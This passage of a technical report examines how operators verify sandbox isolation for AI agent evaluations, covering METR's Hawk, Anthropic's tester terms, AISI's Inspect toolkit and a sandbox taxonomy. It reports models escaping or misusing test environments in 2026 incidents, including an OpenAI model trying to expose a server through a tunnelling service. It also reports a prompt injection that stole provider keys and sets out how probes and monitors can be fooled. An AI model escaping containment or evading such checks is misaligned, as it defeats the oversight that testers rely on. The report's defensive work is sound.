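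Locking the configuration is the best of these because it acts before any data can leave. Besides restricting the management sockets and the network rules to the gate's user account, the operator must keep the guest from writing to any settings file that the gate or the sandbox reads. For example, GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* reports that the agent could overwrite its sandbox's settings file. SRT reads the file only at the start of a session, so this would not have changed a session already running, but a later session that read the same file could have started with the attacker's settings. GitLab fixed this in a code change of the same name, which moved the file to a directory that the agent cannot write to.

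Repeated checks can catch any change that the original check could detect. If the gate checks every minute, an unplanned opening at a random time stays open for an average of 30 seconds before the next check begins. That helps with a misconfiguration that would otherwise last for months, but a program can send out a password in far less than a second. The repeated checks also cannot include the test image's probes unless the operator stops the workload to free its interface.

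An expiring approval is useful when one program checks the machine and another starts it, perhaps after a wait in a queue. The approval should identify the machine, include the hash of its checked state, and work only once. Before starting the machine, the second program should check that the current state still matches the hash, because the state can change before the approval expires.

The host watches for changes and automatically stops the machine when one occurs. On Linux, `nft monitor` reports changes to firewall rules and `ip monitor` reports changes to interfaces and routes. The gate should start watching before it reads the state, because it would otherwise miss any change made after the reading but before the watch began. If the watcher stops, the gate should treat that as a change.

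When the watcher reports a change, the gate can pause the guest with QEMU's `stop` command and save a copy of its memory for investigation before destroying it. Tightening the firewall and letting the guest continue would be riskier because existing connections might stay open. In Kubernetes, for example, whether a new policy closes them depends on the network plugin.

An operator who runs short tasks can lock the configuration and use a new machine for each task, without repeating the checks. For a task that lasts days, the watcher and the repeated checks are worth the extra work, because even a well-run host will probably change in that time.

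### What refusals cost

A gate that refuses whenever a check hits an error or times out will also refuse some isolated machines. Suppose each of five checks has a 1% chance of an error or timeout on an isolated machine, independently of the others. The gate would then refuse about 4.9% of isolated machines (1 − 0.99⁵), or 49 out of 1,000. If it repeated all five checks once after a refusal, and the second attempt was independent of the first, it would refuse about 2 out of 1,000.

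Repeating the checks is reasonable after an error or a timeout, but dangerous after a failure, because a machine that is not isolated may eventually pass by chance. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of detecting such a machine, the machine has a 10% chance of passing a single attempt but a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of passing at least one of three. After a failure, the workload should therefore stay on hold, and the checks should not be repeated, until somebody has found the cause.

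Some refusals affect many users at once. On 3 June 2026, new projects with the default configuration could not start GitLab's agent workflows while the sandbox was active. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces this to a change in the default configuration and the sandbox proxy's incomplete support for WebSocket connections. Customised setups still worked, so a user in a hurry could probably have run the workflow without a sandbox by switching to a custom image without SRT. GitLab rolled out a fix the same day, but during a longer failure more people would look for a workaround like this.

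A bypass meant for emergencies can easily become routine. Asking a person to approve each exception is weak protection if the requests are frequent. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. If a gate must have a bypass, the bypass should apply to one named check on one machine, expire soon, and leave a record that somebody reviews. Someone other than the person under pressure to get the job running should approve the bypass.

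Disabling a feature is often an alternative to weakening isolation. For example, an agent's project may list outside tools that the sandbox blocks, which fills the log with errors. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* proposes that the flow skip those tools and continue, and requires that the change not weaken network isolation.

Another way to reduce the disruption is to run less of the agent inside the virtual machine, as Anthropic does in Claude Cowork. Cowork originally ran the whole agent there, including the agent loop, which sends requests to the AI model and acts on its replies. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out to the user's computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still answer the user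 and help find the fault.

Anthropic argues that this had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network controls on any code the agent executes. The argument is convincing for that code, since a hostile program that the agent downloads and runs is still confined by the same boundary. An operator can also still refuse to run code until the machine passes its checks, in which case the user loses code execution but keeps the rest of the product.

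The argument is weaker for the loop. Anthropic explains that in the original design, no process outside the machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception. The loop now runs outside and still handles text from files and websites that may contain hostile instructions. The damage a misled agent could do there depends on which actions the loop can take without going through the machine. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it and some had to work with host programs. In a similar design, the loop and every local tool belong on the approved list of channels.

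## How AI laboratories, evaluators and products check isolation

AI organisations publish a mixture of software controls, instructions for people, and plans. The differences matter because software controls still work when somebody forgets about them. METR's Hawk has many such controls, and METR documents their limits.

### Hawk's standard and strict levels

A Hawk user submits an eval set, a group of evaluation tasks with shared settings. Hawk gives each attempt at a task its own sandbox, made of one or more containers that METR calls services. For example, one service might run the agent's commands while another holds the program that scores the agent's answers.

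As of 2 December 2026, METR offers two isolation levels:

| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the sandbox can reach | The task's author | Whoever configures the eval set |
| Internet access if nobody asks for it | None | None |
| Can a program gain privileges it did not start with? | Yes | No |
| Boundary between the sandbox and the machine's kernel | Usually none (an ordinary container) | gVisor or a microVM |

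Standard is the default unless the deployment's operator changes it to strict. Under standard, a task's author can give the sandbox access to the whole internet with one line in the task's files, `network_mode: bridge`, so an operator has to read the files of every task in an eval set to know what the set can reach. Under strict, the hosts listed in the eval set replace any listed in the task, so the operator's intended access is listed in one place and a checker can compare the sandbox with it.

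Hawk normally refuses an unsuitable task before any attempt begins:

| What strict refuses | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| A task that asks for network access when the eval set allows none | Allow the hosts in the eval set, or remove the request |
| A task that sets its own DNS server, extra ports or name overrides, or turns off its network policies | Remove the setting |
| A task with no sandbox, if the user chose strict explicitly | Add a sandbox, or run that task at standard |
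| A task that creates new samples while it runs | Use a fixed dataset, or run at standard |
| An evaluation in which a person logs in to the sandbox | Use a microVM or gVisor at standard |
| A service that needs a graphics processor (GPU) | Set `allow_gpu`, which gives up the kernel boundary for that service |

METR tells users that if a strict run starts, "every control of strict is in place", but this assurance has limits. With `allow_gpu`, the service that uses the GPU runs as an ordinary container on the machine's own kernel. METR advises compensating by removing internet access, monitoring more closely or using dedicated machines. If strict is only the deployment's default, Hawk accepts tasks that have no sandbox. Limiting web search and other tools run by model providers requires a separate setting and restricted credentials.

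Two strict runs can also have different kernel boundaries. Some deployments use Nitro Sandboxes for strict runs, but Hawk falls back to gVisor if a sandbox needs a storage volume or is too large, and records the reason in the runner's log. A user who needs a microVM can prevent this fallback by requesting `nitro` by name. Hawk then refuses a sandbox with a volume, and a sandbox that is too large waits for a machine that may never become available.

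### When one service opens the whole sandbox

At its standard setting, Hawk grants internet access to the whole sandbox. If one service sets `network_mode: bridge`, every other service in that sandbox can also reach the internet, except those that set `network_mode: none`. An author who wants only the agent's container online could therefore unintentionally connect the container that holds the answers.

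METR handles this by rejecting files whose meaning Hawk cannot preserve:

| Configuration | Why Hawk rejects it |
|---|---|
| One service opens the internet while another is only on a network marked `internal: true` | The author wanted the second service offline, and Hawk cannot keep it offline |
| One service has `network_mode: bridge`, another has no network setting, and the file declares no networks | Docker would keep the two apart, but Hawk can do so only if the file declares networks |
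| A service has both `network_mode: none` and a list of networks | The two settings contradict each other |
| `network_mode` has any value other than `none` or `bridge` | Hawk supports only these two |

These refusals are useful because task authors often write such files for Docker, where the same lines can produce a different network. An author who tested a task on a laptop could tell the operator in good faith that the scoring service was offline, but that could be false when the task ran in Hawk.

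METR recommends putting a scorer or a hidden test set in its own service with `network_mode: none`. The runner can still read and write files there through the cluster's control interface, which network policies do not cover. When an evaluation has human participants, Hawk keeps port 2222 open for their SSH logins even with `none`. METR warns that a person with a shell can connect an isolated sandbox to their own computer regardless of the network policy.

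### Hawk sandboxes with no network card

Two of Hawk's runtimes can leave out the network card. A strict Nitro Sandbox that uses no network has no card unless the operator has changed the default. The other runtime, Kata, is open source and runs containers in microVMs. It has three network modes. The machine has no card in `lockdown`, a card that reaches only the task's other services in `peer`, and an ordinary card in `open`. Hawk uses `lockdown` for a task with one service and `peer` for a task with several, unless the user sets the mode.

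A sandbox without a network card can still have internet access. On deployments that support it, a strict eval set can let Nitro Sandboxes send TCP connections through a proxy outside the machine, which can connect to any public host on any port.

With this arrangement, the sandbox's name lookups return a stand-in address for almost any name, including names that do not exist, and Hawk accepts each connection before the proxy has reached the destination. As a result, a port scan from inside finds every port open. For a similar reason, health checks that only open a TCP connection would always pass in Kata's `lockdown` and `peer` modes, so Hawk removes them. A probe that treated an accepted connection as proof of an open route would raise false alarms here, so it should wait for a reply containing its own token or look for the token in the listener's log.

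The proxy logs the host, port and byte count of each connection it carries. METR describes the log as best-effort and says it can lose records. The log is therefore good evidence of the connections it records, but weaker evidence that no others occurred.

### Keeping model keys out of the sandbox

Hawk's runner makes every model call for the agent from outside the sandbox, and the sandbox has neither a provider's key nor the address of Middleman, the server that handles model requests. The runner identifies itself to Middleman with a short-lived token belonging to the user, so it doesn't hold a provider's key either. Hawk rejects an eval set that contains an `api_key` setting. METR says this separation holds with every sandbox provider, whereas many of Hawk's network guarantees apply only on Kubernetes.

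VirtusLab, a software consultancy, cites a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report that shows why keeping keys out of a sandbox is useful. An attacker used prompt injection, in which a model mistakes hostile text for instructions, against an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox. The attacker obtained production keys for several providers and used them in a further campaign.

Hawk's separation protects the keys from the agent but offers less protection against a malicious task author. The author's Python code runs in the runner, which has open internet access and holds the user's token. That code could presumably send the token to an outside server or use it to make model requests until the token expired.

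### The check Hawk leaves to its users

METR states that Hawk "does not yet run a pre-flight sandbox-escape probe" and does not automatically validate the configuration before a cyber evaluation. The refusals described above only block settings that Hawk does not permit. Access to the whole internet is a permitted setting, so Hawk cannot detect when somebody has enabled it by mistake.

METR leaves that comparison to people. It recommends reading the generated settings before a sensitive run, and also the separate network policy if the sandbox uses a proxy. The allowed domains, address ranges and broader categories of destination should include entries such as `*` or `world` only if the operator meant to allow open internet access. METR also recommends launching one small run before a large one, since most refusals happen when a run starts.

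This review would probably catch a mistaken grant of internet access. It would not catch a network plugin that fails to enforce a correct policy, because the generated settings would look the same either way. An operator can cover that case by running a probe in the same configuration and checking whether it reaches an outside listener. The review is also a manual step that Hawk does not enforce, so someone in a hurry can skip it.

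The advice differs for other sandbox providers. With Docker, `network_mode: none` removes the container's network interface, but Hawk's rules against reaching the operator's private network do not apply. For EC2, Modal and other cloud services, METR tells operators to verify isolation with the provider before relying on it.

### Anthropic's terms for outside testers

Anthropic changed its own controls and its expectations of testers after the July 2026 disclosures. In its 31 August post, Anthropic reports running automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, which Anthropic was still fixing when it published the post.

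The monitors could not have detected an open route that no model tried. Anthropic does not say how many misconfigurations there were or describe them, so other operators cannot use the findings to test their own machines.

Anthropic had already moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It had also deployed a classifier, a program that monitors a model's actions as they happen, to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags such an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic was also having pre-release models attack the virtual machine software to find weaknesses.

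In its best practices for outside testers, Anthropic recommends that cyber evaluations run by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox. It adds that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins".

Anthropic uses "should" to recommend these practices, but it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. It resumed external cyber evaluations with the practices in place. Verification is therefore a commitment for those testers and advice for everyone else. Anthropic does not explain how to verify the configuration, whether testers must send it the results, or what happens if they skip the check. Nothing in the post indicates that software would stop an unverified evaluation from starting.

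The practices also include a more ambitious test before an evaluation, in which the model under test analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic suggests testing at length because a full evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

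Having a model try to escape the sandbox is a good way to find faults that the tester had not thought of. A successful escape gives the tester a concrete fault to fix. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, since the model may have missed the route, given up too soon or concealed a success. If the tester disconnects the network for the escape test and reconnects it for the evaluation, the test cannot show whether the evaluation's network configuration is closed, so the tester still needs to check that configuration from the host.

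Several of the other practices apply during the run. Prompts should tell a model not to access the internet rather than that it has no access, so a configuration mistake doesn't make the prompt false. Testers should confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents facing an offline target often look for other ways to succeed. They should also continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic plans to work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

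These terms do not cover customers who use Anthropic's ordinary models with safeguards. Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners who can use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

### Matching isolation to risk with AISI's toolkit

Hawk's runner is built on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for testing what AI models can do. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in August 2025, describes three plugins that provide sandboxes for Inspect. The Docker Compose plugin is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin can simulate more complex environments and start or stop containers as needed. For high-risk evaluations, AISI offers a plugin for Proxmox, which runs virtual machines.

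AISI's accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the host machine, and network isolation controls what it can contact. For each evaluation, a senior person responsible for the risk and a technical lead decide together how much isolation is appropriate on each axis.

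Treating the axes separately is sensible, because in AISI's own July 2026 incident the host isolation held while the agents misused the open network. The announcement helps a team choose its isolation, but the team still needs to check separately that the running sandbox matches that choice.

UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect handles a model's tool calls in its main process but usually runs work such as shell commands in the sandbox. All three plugins share this design. The sandbox receives commands from outside and doesn't need to run the evaluation itself. UK AISI was still considering the risk that a sandboxed agent might use the sandbox's replies to reach Inspect's own code.

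UK AISI helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the sandbox plugins. AISI says Apollo replaced its own evaluation framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and cited secure agent sandboxes as one reason. A shared toolkit means teams don't each have to write their own isolation code, but a fault in a widely used plugin would affect every team that uses it.

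### OpenAI's and Irregular's plans

OpenAI's and Irregular's August 2026 statements about outside testing mostly describe future work. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on scope with testers, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials and monitoring. It also planned to meet national AI institutes, testers and other laboratories to develop shared practices. The announcement does not require testers to verify a sandbox before a run.

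OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and tested them with simulated attacks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company also introduced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring.

Irregular wrote in August that it was introducing new protocols to prevent setup mistakes. It also called for a more systematic process to revalidate evaluations before each run. The stated purpose of this revalidation is to find fictional company names that match real websites, since somebody may register a matching domain after the evaluation's author has checked. An evaluation could therefore pass revalidation with its internet connection still open.

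Irregular had also begun to set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment, and it promised an open white paper on best practices, an effort OpenAI said it looked forward to joining. Irregular's post contains little that other testers can use. The Record noted that the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents.

According to OpenAI's account of the AISI case, AISI did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and could not use their internet access. One OpenAI model used a public tunnelling service to try to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet. The setup did not work, but permission to connect outwards can also give outsiders a way in. If a plan lists only "internet access: yes", a checker cannot tell from it whether to allow such a tunnel.

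### Grading sandboxes from 0 to 4

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (March 2026) grades sandboxes on seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Customers may find these grades easier to compare than pages of settings. The first version covers 26 products and is marked as pending community review.

aliathiullah, in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, reproduces the scoring rules. Each layer receives a strength from 0 to 4, as in these examples for the network layer:

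| Strength | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Unrestricted access |
| 1 | The sandboxed program can ignore the control | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2 | A separate program enforces the control, and the operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic through a redirect |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and nobody can weaken it during the session | A kernel firewall |
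| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox, or hardware enforces the boundary | No network interface |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust the control. E2B, a service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for strength in compute isolation but only 1 in credentials, because the agent can read secrets in environment variables. Scoring each control separately helps buyers who might otherwise assume that E2B's use of microVMs makes it equally strong everywhere. georgebuilds calls a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials a "false sense of security".

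The network scores are less reliable. An administrator can usually reload a kernel firewall while a sandbox is running, so many of these firewalls don't meet the scale's definition of a 3. The scale also gives a 4, its highest score, to a sandbox with no network device. That rule doesn't work for Hawk, because read literally it would give a 4 to a Nitro Sandbox that has no network device but can reach any public website through its proxy.

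Combined products are also harder to score than the taxonomy suggests. georgebuilds takes the highest score at each layer, so adding Warden, a policy tool, raises E2B's credential score from 1 to 2. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, and E2B meets this standard only with Warden. Taking the highest score is reasonable if all traffic must pass through both controls. But if the guest can use either of two routes, the lowest score is the relevant one, because malicious code can take the weaker route. Even a sandbox that meets all three thresholds could leak data through an allowed service, as in the Claude Cowork attack.

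The main problem for an operator about to start a machine is that the grade applies to the product, not to that machine's configuration. If a product has a network filter that is off by default, its published score is based on the filter being on. If a product has several modes, the score is for the strongest one. An operator could therefore buy a product with a score of 4 and run it in a configuration that deserves a 0.

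The taxonomy includes ast-probe, a program that tests a running sandbox and scores it. aliathiullah treats these results as verified and prefers them to scores based on documentation. But ast-probe runs inside the sandbox, where an untrusted guest could falsify the results. Even without tampering, it can give a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel a compute score of 0 because it doesn't detect that the machine is virtual. It also cannot detect monitoring on the host, and its network tests contact only well-known public addresses. It is useful for detecting changes to a sandbox since the last test, but the decision to start a workload should be based on a host-side check.

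TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, is more favourable. He found no other framework that scored the containment of a single agent sandbox. But when he tried to grade the environment that OpenAI's models broke out of in July, he found that OpenAI had published too little to grade most layers. He also notes that nearly all the taxonomy's product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests, and that no layer covers what happens after containment fails. Coder has a commercial interest in how buyers judge sandboxes, but readers can check these criticisms against the taxonomy's own rules.

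AI Engineer proposes a list of separate claims, each with its own evidence, instead of a grade. For example, the claim that a workload has limited memory requires evidence of the limits in force and a test that tries to exceed them. The list takes longer to read than a score, but a gate can act on it because each claim is either supported for this machine or not.

### Who should check when several parties are involved

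The laboratory that owns a model, the company that tests it and the cloud provider that owns the servers can each check different things. The tester can usually read the firewall rules and allowlists for its sandboxes. The laboratory knows what it agreed to and can withhold the model. If the tester rents virtual machines, only the cloud provider can inspect the hypervisor underneath them.

In its terms, Anthropic asks the tester to verify the configuration. The tester is best placed to do this, but should check the configuration against a written plan that the laboratory has approved, because a tester who has misunderstood the plan may pass a machine with an open route.

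If the sandbox needs the laboratory's API to run the model, the laboratory can also enforce the checks by issuing a key for one evaluation only after it receives a complete set of passed checks. A tester who forgot the check could not then start the evaluation. This would enforce what Anthropic says "should" happen, but it would also delay evaluations when the laboratory's own system fails.

A laboratory can check the tester's report by running the outside listener itself and giving the tester a fresh token for each probe. If a token arrives from a sandbox that should be closed, the laboratory has direct evidence of an open route. The absence of a token is weaker evidence of isolation, because the tester may have run the probe on a different machine or not at all. The laboratory would therefore also need a positive control and evidence of which machine the tester used.

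These checks have to be automatic to keep up with the pace of testing. Irregular says it typically runs thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. A person could approve the plan once, but couldn't carefully inspect each sandbox in that time.

Cloud customers often have to accept the provider's word that a sandbox is isolated. LatticeFlow's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a product check that does this openly. For agents on Anthropic's cloud, the check relies on Anthropic's guarantee that isolation outside the sandbox contains an agent with full administrator rights inside. For self-hosted sandboxes, where the check cannot verify the isolation from outside, it raises an error. An error is the right response to missing evidence, but the cloud result should be recorded as a provider's guarantee, since the check has not tested the boundary.

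The customer's own settings need checking even if the provider's guarantee is sound. For example, Amazon can keep customers' virtual machines separate from one another while a customer connects its own machine to the internet. The tester should check the network rules, credentials and proxies it controls, and state which remaining claims depend on the cloud provider.

The parties also need to agree on how quickly to report a failure. AISI detected the unusual traffic on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI did not learn of it until 3 August. During those six days, OpenAI could not check whether its other testers had made the same mistake. OpenAI's planned review includes clearer notification rules.

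Anthropic has also planned to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents. An outside reviewer cannot easily approve thousands of short runs, but it can test whether the laboratory and tester would notice a fault. With their permission, it could open a forbidden route on a test machine that holds no real workload and check whether the gate blocks the run from starting.
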